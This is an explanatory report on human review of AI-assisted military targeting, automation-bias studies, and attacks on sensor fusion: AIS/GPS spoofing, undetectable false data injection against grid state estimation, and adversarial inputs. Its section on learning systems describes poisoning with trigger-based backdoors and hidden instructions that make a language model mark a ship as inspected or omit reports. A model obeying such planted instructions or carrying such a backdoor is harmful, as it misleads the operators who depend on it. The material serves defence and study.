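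*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco as saying that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. The original study reports a hundredfold difference in staff, not in time, and does not measure accuracy.

CSIS gives no baseline for its tenfold figure. The number of targets struck in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets people prepared before the war. The three tenfold claims measure different things, so they do not confirm one another, and some may have come from the same line in a briefing.

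The speed claims can be tested against a remark by Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If so, the work could go ten times faster without any loss of analysis, with gathering cut to 7% of the old total time and analysis kept at 3%. But if language models made the work another five times faster, it would take 2% of the old time, less than the analysis alone used to take. People would have to spend less time thinking, or software would have to do some of the thinking. Cukor's percentages are rough, but large speed gains eventually have to reduce the time people spend making judgements.

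There is reasonably good evidence that Maven lets a small team process many more targets. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but no one has published measurements of this.

### How people respond to software's advice

Human review helps only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject software's advice when it deserves trust. The USS Vincennes crew's mistaken report that an airliner was descending may be an example of algorithm aversion.

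*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people agree with software doesn't measure either tendency. Someone who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right 95% of the time will score well without checking anything. Researchers therefore have to include some incorrect advice when they test people.

An early example is *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, in which participants picked a terrorist from a group of suspects. Almost nobody chose suspect C unprompted. When told that AI had identified C, 35% chose C, explaining that they trusted AI not to make mistakes.

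*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether each suggestion was right.

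People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. These rates include switches to the right answer, so they measure the advice's overall influence, not just the errors it caused.

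In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for age, skill and other differences.

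The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference. Military training may explain the contrast, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely above chance.

The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures probably overstate their distrust. AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a narrower selection. Cadets who kept a correct answer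 after the AI agreed with it would then be wrongly counted as rejecting advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

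The two results may differ mainly because Holbrook's participants had nothing to check. The symbol had gone, and their average confidence in their first answer was only 55%. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was still in the picture. Other differences, including the talking robot, may have contributed. Neither experiment reproduces a military headquarters, but together they suggest that a reviewer who sees only a label and a score is likely to defer, and that one who sees the image and knows what to look for is less likely to defer.

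In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated for longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. Participants tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher, so the seriousness of a decision may not protect it from bad advice. Accurate software can also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

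In all the experiments that asked for a first answer, participants gave it before they received advice. A reviewer who sees Maven's yellow box has the software's answer from the start. For difficult cases, a second reviewer could label the unmarked image and then compare the answers.

None of this covers an enemy vehicle that the software fails to flag. A reviewer who looks only at the boxes the software draws will miss it, so some people also have to search unmarked images.

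### The time available for each target

Suppose 20 people work for 12 hours and review 1,000 proposed targets. The staffing is hypothetical because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in the Iran war.

time per target = 20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

If two people must examine each target independently, each person has 7.2 minutes per target. If the software proposes 3,000 targets for every 1,000 that the force strikes, one reviewer has 4.8 minutes per proposal. At the Iran war's average of 342 targets a day, the same team would have 42 minutes per target. According to Probasco, Army leaders have also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, whether to choose a target or dismiss it. At that rate, each of twenty people would have 72 seconds per decision.

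Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on the target. A launcher on a live video feed may need two minutes. A building may need old and new images, a search of public maps and a call to someone who knows the area. If 900 simple cases take five minutes each, 99 minutes remain for each of the other 100. Software can sort the cases, but the reviewers should be able to move any case to the group that gets more time.

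Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewers who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets, 8.3% of the time, would approve about four of them. If they followed it half the time, which is closer to Holbrook's result, they would approve 25. Both rates come from artificial tasks, but the sixfold difference shows why knowing that a human reviews every target is little help in judging safety without the reviewers' error rate. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality".

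A backlog adds to the pressure on reviewers. At 14.4 minutes per case, 20 reviewers can finish about 83 cases an hour. If software proposes 100 an hour, about 200 will be waiting after 12 hours. The system should let unreviewed proposals expire, because automatic approval would approve proposals nobody had checked whenever reviewers fell behind.

### Approval, pre-set limits and sampling

People can approve each action, set limits in advance within which software may act, or check a random sample of its results. Each suits a different amount of time and a different kind of mistake:

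| | Approval of each action | Pre-set limits | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Examine every proposal before it takes effect | Decide beforehand what the software may do, where and for how long | Check a random share of the results afterwards |
| Time needed per case | Minutes or hours | None, apart from a chance to intervene | None for most cases |
| Suitable uses | Strikes on buildings, boarding a ship | Defence against incoming missiles, collision warnings | Image labels, search results, routine summaries |
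| Main weakness | It becomes a formality when cases arrive too fast | An unforeseen case can fall within the limits | Mistakes take effect before anyone finds them |

Human approval makes sense for decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait. A fixed building will still be there in an hour, so there is rarely a good reason to limit the reviewer to 72 seconds. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse and should not have a quota of approvals to meet.

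Pre-set limits suit cases where approval would come too late. Defenders with about a minute to respond cannot study each missile if several arrive together. A commander could allow automatic fire only at objects that fly faster than any friendly aircraft in the area, head for the ship and stay outside the friendly aircraft's return routes. Broader limits could lead to another mistake like the Tornado shootdown. Limits should also lapse when their assumptions fail. If the IFF equipment breaks, for instance, the system should return to individual approval when time allows.

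Checking a random sample works well for large sets of results in which each error is minor and correctable. Suppose a model labels 10,000 ships and analysts check 300 at random. If they find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That still allows for almost 100 wrong labels, which is tolerable for a traffic survey but not for a target list. Analysts should draw extra samples after a change of weather, region or model, because a monthly average can hide a day with many errors.

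One system can use all three. A port could check a sample of the labels on its ship images, let software sound a collision alarm within fixed limits, and require an officer's approval before a patrol boat stops anyone. If the decision depends on one of the sampled labels, the officer should check that label again, because a 1% error rate that was acceptable for the map may be too high for deciding whether to board a ship.

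## Detecting false sensor data

Comparing a label with an image works only if the image shows what it seems to show, and averaging two radar reports works only if both came from real echoes. An opponent can make either condition false. Jamming drowns out a signal with radio noise, while spoofing sends false signals that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. A decoy is a physical imitation, such as an inflatable tank, that can mislead even though the sensor records it accurately. A compromised sensor is one whose hardware, software or reports have been altered, possibly by its owner.

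### Effects on the combined picture

Suppose a tanker is approaching a port that has a radar, a camera and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the maritime counterpart of ADS-B. International rules require larger ships and all passenger ships to broadcast their identity, position and speed over AIS. The position normally comes from satellite navigation such as GPS.

| | What happens | What the combined picture shows | Likely first clue |
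|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The tanker's GPS receiver loses its position | A gap, or an old position | Other ships nearby lose theirs too |
| Spoofing | The receiver computes a false position and AIS broadcasts it | The tanker in the wrong place, or twice | The broadcast and the radar echo disagree |
| Decoy | A small barge with a metal reflector returns a tanker-sized echo | A second tanker | The camera shows a barge |
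| Compromised sensor | Someone alters the port radar's software | False, shifted or missing ships anywhere in the radar's coverage | The camera and AIS disagree with the radar |

Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing, because a jammed receiver shows an error while a spoofed one appears to work normally. As with IFF, the display must distinguish a missing signal from the absence of a ship.

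Checking only that a sensor works will not expose a decoy. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield* that soldiers displayed inflatable copies of a howitzer and a light armoured vehicle at a French Army innovation day in September 2026. General Bruno Baratz, who heads the army's Future Combat Command, also spoke of simulating command posts electronically. Suppose half of the apparent howitzers in an area are inflatable and the copies look perfect on camera. Even ten cameras would leave the odds that a given howitzer is real at 1 to 1. If a heat sensor detects a warm engine beside 80% of real howitzers and 10% of decoys, one detection raises those odds to 8 to 1. The enemy could lower them again by putting heaters in the decoys.

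### False positions at sea

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah in May 2025 after its AIS track jumped onto a false straight line. It was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) reports that the AIS tracks of other ships in the area had jumped onto the same line in January 2025. The latitudes matched to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre, which suggests that the same source was still operating or had started again.

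The study covers AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The software looked for ships that reported impossible movements, then for places where several ships did so at once. It found 31 persistent hotspots, and 2,663 vessels spent a total of 31,328 hours reporting implausible positions. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan, probably as a side effect of jamming or spoofing meant for drones and missiles.

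The researchers see strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of the 31 hotspots. Outside evidence, such as incident reports or earlier spoofing in the same waters, supports 13 of those. For the other nine, the pattern is the only evidence. The number of ships affected depends heavily on the counting rules. In the Gulf of Mexico, a one-day event on 31 December affected 13 vessels under the strict rule and 1,196 under the loose one. The researchers found the same pattern in public data from a US agency, so a fault in their commercial feed is an unlikely explanation. But AIS records only the position a receiver computed, not the signal it received, so the data can't show who caused the event or how.

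Some ships falsify their own positions. The sanctioned oil tanker Hyperion reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual, which suggests that the false data came from the tanker itself. The tanker could also have hidden by switching off AIS, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. Raymaker and colleagues counted between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their positions.

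Interference around the Strait of Hormuz, which the study had detected by early 2025, became much worse during the 2026 war with Iran. By November it was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation (Harding, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). Ships far from any war have had trouble too. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes interference on the night of 29 January 2026, when seven ships were approaching the port of Long Beach. In October the British government advised the maritime sector to practise alternatives to GPS (Yachting Monthly, *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026).

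An opponent can also invent a ship. On 22 November 2026 an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites. By the next day it seemed to have passed the American blockade outside Hormuz, which would have been the first such passage since July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, lists several reasons for doubt: the ship had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps throughout its working life; its radio identity matched no ship in the organisation's database; it had no earlier voyages; and several other tracking services did not show it. MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was spoofed. Satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz*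 (2026). The record checks took only minutes, but they would not have exposed a false track that used a real tanker's identity.

False tracks of real warships have appeared before. In June 2021, tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Harbour webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa, the naval analyst H I Sutton reported at the time. Four years earlier, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, publicised the spoofing of many ships at once in the Black Sea, according to its *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

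Missing broadcasts also distort the picture. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) reported that on 24 September 2026 independent trackers were counting single-digit numbers of ships through Hormuz in each direction, while US naval data showed about 30 transits a day. Its *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) reported that on 12 November the trackers' count was still in single or low double digits, against about 34 transits with US assistance. Neither notice explains the difference, but ships that switched off AIS could account for much of it. Sharma's *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (2026) points out that such ships remain visible to radar and satellites, so a navy can count ships that a public website misses.

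### The residual test

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity and read 10, 10 and 13. The average is 11, and the residuals, or differences from it, are −1, −1 and +2. To judge whether such a disagreement is too large for chance, the software squares each residual, divides by the square of the meter's usual error and adds up the results. If the usual error is 0.5:

total = (1 + 1 + 4) / 0.25 = 24

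With three working meters, the total exceeds 6 about one time in 20 and exceeds 24 about six times in a million, so the software should raise an alarm.

If an attacker shifts all three meters to 13, the residuals are zero and the alarm doesn't sound, because the test measures whether the meters agree. The false readings don't need to be identical. If the true readings are 9.8, 10.1 and 10.1, adding 3 to each gives 12.8, 13.1 and 13.1. The average rises from 10 to 13, but the residuals remain −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

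An attacker who controls two of the three meters can make the correct reading look false. If the attacker's meters both read 13 and the third correctly reads 10, the correct reading has the largest residual. Software that discards the reading with the largest residual would remove it and then find that the other two agree perfectly.

### False readings in a power grid

Grid operators use the same test on thousands of readings at once. They can't measure everything, so software calculates the state of the grid from the available meters, a process called state estimation. In the simpler of the two standard models:

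z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives the expected readings for any state, based on how the lines connect and their electrical properties. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and examines the residuals, z − Hx̂.

For example, a small substation might receive 10 megawatts and send 4 along line A and 6 along line B. If an attacker changes only the incoming reading to 13, the three readings no longer add up. The best fit is then 12 megawatts in, 5 out along A and 7 out along B, so every residual is 1 megawatt in size. The software can detect an error but can't identify which meter is wrong. If the attacker also changes line B's reading to 9, the readings add up again, because 13 = 4 + 9.

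Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general rule, which they had first presented in 2009. If the false change to the readings has the form Hc, where c is any change to the state, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The differences between the readings and the estimated values are exactly the same as before, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones will too. In the substation, c is an extra 3 megawatts coming in with no change on line A, so Hc adds 3 megawatts to the reading on the incoming meter, 0 to line A and 3 to line B.

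The attacker needs to know H and to control enough readings. H changes whenever engineers switch a line off for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. To control readings, the attacker has to tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or alter the data on its way to the control centre. But in simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter usually needed to alter only 10 to change one chosen part of the state by a chosen amount.

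Their result applies to a simplified model that is less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that the estimate makes no sense. However, *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to the full model used for alternating current. A residual measures how far the readings are from any physically possible state of the grid, so it can't expose false readings that describe a possible one. The paper also shows that an attacker could learn to produce such readings from historical data, without the grid's exact model.

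### Later grid defences

Protecting meters helps only if enough of them are protected. If the substation's operator makes only line B's meter impossible to alter, an attacker can still add 3 megawatts to the readings of both the incoming meter and line A's meter, and the resulting readings of 13, 7 and 6 still add up. Protecting two meters prevents a hidden change because their readings determine the third. In general, the protected readings must determine the grid's whole state by themselves, which requires at least as many readings as the state has unknowns.

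Another defence looks for readings that agree too well. Three meters with a usual error of 0.5 would almost never all read exactly 13.00. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found that false readings generated by neural networks have a similar flaw. The networks reproduce the regular patterns in old data but not the random errors of real meters, so the residuals are too small. The usual test raises an alarm only when the residuals' total is unusually large, and it detected at most 5% of three such attacks. A test that also raises an alarm for unusually small totals had detection rates of up to 99%, with about as many false alarms. The study doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the new test. A change of the form Hc would also pass it, since such a change keeps the real meters' random errors.

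Operators can also make the attacker's knowledge outdated. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their reactance, which affects how power divides between lines. Each adjustment changes H, so a false change based on the old H no longer fits. Operators normally set these devices to keep costs low, so a more effective defence is also more expensive, according to *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025). An attacker can also learn the settings if operators always use the same ones under the same conditions, a weakness that *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) identifies in most existing designs.

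Software can also use more of what engineers know about the grid. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds rules based on the closed loops in the network. These rules separated false readings from normal ones better than learning from data alone. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) reports a method that cut the error from targeted false data by more than 70%. On a model grid with 2,383 connection points, each update took less than a minute on a laptop. These results come from simulated grids, and an operator would still have to plan for the remaining error.

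### Comparing the defences

The same kinds of defence apply to ships, aircraft and grids:

| Defence | Works when | Fails when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated signals | The attacker doesn't have the key | The sender is dishonest or has itself been deceived | New equipment for senders and receivers |
| Protected reference sensors | They can determine the answer by themselves | They cover only part of it, or the attacker reaches them too | Guards, separate links and maintenance |
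| Physical plausibility checks | The false data breaks a physical limit | The false data stays within normal limits | Rejecting true but unusual reports |
| Independent kinds of sensor | Each measures something different and reports separately | They share a clock, a link or a database | More equipment and more matching errors |
| Rules that tolerate dishonest reporters | Honest reporters are in the majority | One flaw affects most of them | Less precision |

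Authentication has to cover the message an attacker would fake. Most civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, which makes it easier to deceive a ship's receiver. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their civilian navigation data, but someone could still invent a tanker by sending false AIS messages, which doesn't require a false satellite signal. Signing AIS messages would make this harder, but a ship whose receiver accepted a false position would still sign and broadcast it.

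Plausibility checks should consider a ship's reports over time, because many ships send an occasional implausible one. Raymaker and colleagues treated a position as suspicious if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay more than 5 km from where a Kalman filter predicted the ship would be. Before any data cleaning, 36% of vessels had at least one report beyond the 5 km limit. The researchers flagged a ship only when 70% of its reports over 30 minutes were suspicious, and this rule flagged about 0.7% of vessels. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the system never flagged more than 1%.

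That strictness makes the results credible, but a ship's captain needs a more sensitive setting. The method ignores errors below 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference that affects only one ship, but an error of 500 m can put a ship on a reef. A Kalman filter can also miss a false position that drifts slowly, because it treats the drift as the ship's own motion. The captain can check the GPS position against the radar distance to a charted lighthouse, because a false satellite signal can't change the radar measurement.

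Independence also depends on who can influence a source. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes a US research programme on fighting in cities, in which the enemy tried to mislead the fusion software. Kott and Milks considered detailed maps and the positions of friendly troops fairly safe from manipulation, but sightings of the enemy and estimates of enemy plans much easier to distort. A port can sort its inputs the same way. An outsider would find it hard to change the port's charts or its list of expected arrivals, so a supertanker that appears on AIS but not on the list deserves a closer look.

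When some sensors may be dishonest, the median, or middle value, is safer than the average. Suppose five meters read 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 13 and 13, and the last two are false. The average is 11.2 and the median is 10.1. If a third meter also falsely reads 13, the median becomes 13, so the method works only while fewer than half of the meters are false. The median is also less precise when the meters are honest. With many meters and bell-curve errors, it needs about 57% more meters to match the precision of an average. Sensors that have no trusted centre and must agree by exchanging unsigned messages can do so only if fewer than a third of them are dishonest.

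Averages are especially vulnerable to extreme values. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives an example of 20 sensors that average their measurements to decide whether a signal is present. Two false measurements are enough to make the network report a signal that doesn't exist. Discarding extreme measurements before averaging helps, but an attacker who learns the cut-off can stay just below it. Kallas therefore treats the choice of cut-off as a game, in which each side picks its best response to the other.

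### True reports that look false

Every defence that rejects unlikely data will sometimes reject true data. The radar filters that hid slow objects from NORAD were plausibility checks, and they removed real balloons. A rule that ships can't exceed 60 knots would discard a true report of a new attack boat that can, which may be the report a navy needs most.

Suppose a network receives 100,000 reports a day. Ten are false, and 100 are true but very unusual. If a check rejects 90% of the false reports and half of the unusual ones, it rejects nine false reports and 50 true ones. Even a check that catches most false reports can reject more true reports than false ones when false reports are much rarer than unusual true ones.

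The system should keep rejected reports and mark them as disputed, with the reason beside each one. For example, the display could show a ship at both its AIS position and its radar position, joined by a line, until someone resolves the difference. Anything that acts automatically, such as a collision alarm, can allow for both positions until then. Showing disputed reports clutters the display, so the software should combine disputes with a common cause. If the reported positions of 200 ships jump at once, operators need one warning about the area, with the affected ships listed underneath.

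An attacker can also exploit a system that automatically cuts off any sensor whose readings differ from the rest. In the three-meter example, an attacker who controls two meters can make the uncompromised one look faulty. A person should check a sensor against a trusted reference before removing it permanently, and the software should keep recording its readings in case the other sensors turn out to be wrong.

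### When more sensors help

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising any one sensor, each attempt is independent, and the system accepts the majority reading. Adding sensors then makes the system much more secure, because the chance that most of them are compromised falls from 10% with one sensor to 2.8% with three and 0.09% with nine.

The result reverses if a single report can trigger an action. With nine sensors, the chance that at least one is compromised is 61%, and each added sensor makes it easier to fool a system that launches a patrol boat whenever any sensor reports an intruder. Requiring a second report before acting would help, but the system would then ignore a real intruder that only one sensor can detect.

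Majority voting among sensors helps less when they share a weakness. If all nine sensors depend on the same satellite signal, and an attacker has a 2% chance of falsifying it, adding more sensors that depend on it can't reduce the chance of a false majority below 2%. The same applies to nine cameras with the same software flaw, or to different models that the same crafted input can fool.

Satellite timing is a common weakness of this kind because sensors that measure different things may all take the time from GPS. Suppose spoofing sets the clocks of a radar, a camera and a transponder receiver back by four seconds, while the command centre keeps the correct time. The centre's software treats every new report as four seconds old and plots an airliner flying at 250 metres per second 1 km ahead of its true position. The three sensors still agree, so the residuals stay small. Their error has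 the form Hc, although the attacker never touched the sensors and doesn't need to know H. If spoofing affects only one of the clocks, the reports disagree and the residual test may catch it.

An error in a ship's GPS position can spread to the shared map. The ship's radar measures distance and bearing from the ship, so if the GPS position is 2 km off, everything the radar detects is 2 km off on the map. If spoofing shifts the GPS positions of several ships by the same amount, their radars place an object at the same wrong position. A radar on land at a surveyed position would reveal the error, provided its clock doesn't depend on GPS either.

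Power grids have a similar problem with instruments that compare the timing of the alternating current at distant places. In a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of one millisecond looks like a phase shift of 18 degrees, which can be mistaken for a large flow of power. Adding more of these instruments improves the residual test only if they don't all get the time from the same source.

A local clock is a cheap safeguard. Even a quartz clock gains or loses only about a second a day, so it would expose a sudden four-second jump, and an atomic clock can expose much smaller or slower changes. Another option is eLoran, a navigation and timing system whose signals come from powerful ground transmitters and are much harder to overpower than satellite signals. The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve eLoran as an input for commercial ships' navigation systems, according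 to RNTF. A ship with both eLoran and satellite navigation could compare them and alert its crew when they differ, but the crew would need a third source, such as radar distances to charted landmarks, to tell which was wrong.

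## Protecting the learning systems from manipulation

An attacker can corrupt the combined picture by manipulating the models that label images, summarise reports and rank targets, even when every radar and camera works correctly. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A crafted input is an object or image designed to make a trained model err. A hidden instruction, or indirect prompt injection, is a command planted in text that a language model will read, and the model may follow it as though its user had written it.

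### Wrong output from working sensors

Suppose a port uses an image model to label ships, a language model to summarise reports and ranking software to decide which ships its patrol boats inspect first.

| | Poisoning | Crafted input | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During training, perhaps months earlier | When the camera records it | When the language model reads it |
| Wrong label | Any ship with a certain deck marking becomes a "fishing boat" | A patterned tarpaulin makes a smuggler's boat a "buoy" | A note in a cargo file makes the model record a ship as inspected |
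| Wrong summary | The model never mentions one shipping company's violations | The summary repeats "buoy" | A line in one email makes the model leave out another |
| Wrong priority | The software has learned that ships from one berth are low-risk | The boat drops off the inspection list | A line in a report makes the model mark it as routine |

Poisoning often creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as the deck marking, so tests without the marking don't reveal it. Unlike a decoy, a crafted input doesn't need to fool people, and an officer who looks at the image sees a boat under an odd tarpaulin. Hidden instructions work because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no guarantee that it will treat only the request as a command.

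Weak access rules make all of this easier, since anyone who can write to a shared data layer can plant documents or change training labels there.

### A fusion-based defence at sea

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tests whether using several sensors can protect a ship's models from manipulation. It uses data from an uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates off the English coast. The boat's operators work ashore and depend on what its display shows them.

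The software put the camera picture, the radar display and a chart of AIS broadcasts into one screen image. Three versions of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, then searched the image for contacts, one version for each type of sensor. They gave each contact a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Three checks each raised or lowered a contact's score by a fixed amount. The first looked for the same contact on the other sensors that should have detected it. The second converted radar positions into the camera's view and tested whether they lined up. The third compared the ship's size in its AIS message with the size of its radar echo, so that a buoy couldn't pass for an oil tanker. If each check is worth 0.3, a contact that starts at 0.7 and fails all three falls to zero. The system displayed the new score and kept the contact, so an operator could still investigate.

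In 300 scenes without an attack, the checks reduced the average error in the scores from 0.38 to 0.25. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack, all meant to make the system report contacts that did not exist. They altered pixels across the screen image, added a conspicuous patch that targeted the camera model, and inserted false AIS and radar contacts. The correct confidence in each case was zero:

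| Attack | Average confidence with no defence | With the fusion checks | With the best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (training on examples of patches) |
| One false contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | None tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | None tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | None tested |

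The paper's headline figures are reductions in squared error of up to 35% for altered pixels and up to 100% for patches and false contacts. The 100% figure for false contacts applies only to cases with a single false contact. With three, the system was still 69% confident on average in ships that weren't there.

JPEG compression, which shrinks an image by discarding fine detail, protected against altered pixels better than the fusion checks did. Compression cut the squared error from 0.50 to 0.20, while the checks cut it to 0.32. Walter and colleagues point out that the results for compression varied more, that it can erase small, distant boats, and that other researchers have altered images in ways that survive it. A system could use both compression and the fusion checks.

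The fusion checks probably did worse against altered pixels than against the patch because altering pixels raised the scores of the radar and AIS models together, so two false contacts could confirm each other. The patch targeted only the camera model, so radar and AIS showed no matching contact. All three models also read the same screen image, which lets an attacker who can alter it tamper with the data from every sensor. Feeding each model directly from its own sensor would remove that shared weakness.

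A check that reduces an unmatched patch to zero could do the same to a real wooden boat that has no AIS and a weak radar echo. The results without an attack include no separate figure for such boats, but the errors ranged more widely with the checks than without them, which could mean the system marked down some real contacts.

The attacks targeted the detectors, not the checks, so the study doesn't show how well the checks would resist someone who knew about them. It also left out poisoning, although the researchers expect that radar would expose a camera model poisoned to mistake a buoy for a tanker. The full system took 0.28 seconds on average to process its input, compared with 0.10 seconds for the detectors alone. The full system's time is slow for a fast drone but easily fits within a radar's four-second rotation.

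### How one sensor can take over

Research on driverless vehicles shows that fusion can also fail. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the software that Baidu's Apollo vehicles used to locate themselves. It used a Kalman filter to combine data from GPS, motion sensors and a laser scanner, whose scans were matched to a detailed map. Their attack, FusionRipper, falsified only the GPS position.

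Fusion usually limited the error that false positions caused. On one recorded drive, the researchers searched for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second period. In 76% of the periods, even these could not move the estimate by 0.9 m, which is enough to take a car off a local road. In 14%, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially.

This happens because the filter, as is usual, gives more weight to more precise sources. If its prediction has an error of 0.05 m and GPS has an error of 0.1 m, GPS gets 20% of the weight. With a limit of three times the combined error, the filter rejects any GPS position more than 0.34 m from the prediction. One false position can therefore move the estimate by about 7 cm at most, and the laser, which reports five times as often as GPS, soon corrects it.

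Now suppose that rain interferes with the laser. The prediction's error grows to 0.5 m and the laser's to 0.4 m, while GPS still has a stated error of 0.1 m:

GPS weight = (1/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.5²) = 100/104 = 96%

The limit also widens to 1.53 m, so the filter accepts a false GPS position 1.5 m to one side and moves the estimate by 1.44 m. Because the GPS measurement appeared precise, the estimate's stated error shrinks to about 0.1 m. The laser then measures the correct position, but this is 1.44 m from the estimate, or 3.5 times their combined error, so the filter rejects it as faulty and nothing corrects the false GPS position.

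Shen and colleagues called this the take-over effect. It was most likely when the filter and the laser both reported large errors. It never happened in simulated data without sensor noise, where the estimate never moved by more than 8 cm.

FusionRipper waits for such a period. On six recorded drives, with the best settings for each drive and two minutes to work, it moved the estimate far enough to leave the road from at least 97% of starting points. Settings chosen in advance succeeded about 84% of the time. On one of the drives, random false positions succeeded less than 4% of the time. The tests used recorded data and software from 2020, so they don't show how often the attack would work on today's cars on real roads. But any tracker that relies on stated errors can fail in the same way. One safeguard is to limit how far a single source can move the estimate while the others are uncertain,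 although this also slows the correction when that source is right.

### Inputs that fool several sensors

A crafted input can make different sensors give the same false result. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and a laser scanner together, and a 2024 study in which a single object fooled a camera, a laser scanner and radar. A 2025 attack instead disturbed the timing between sensors.

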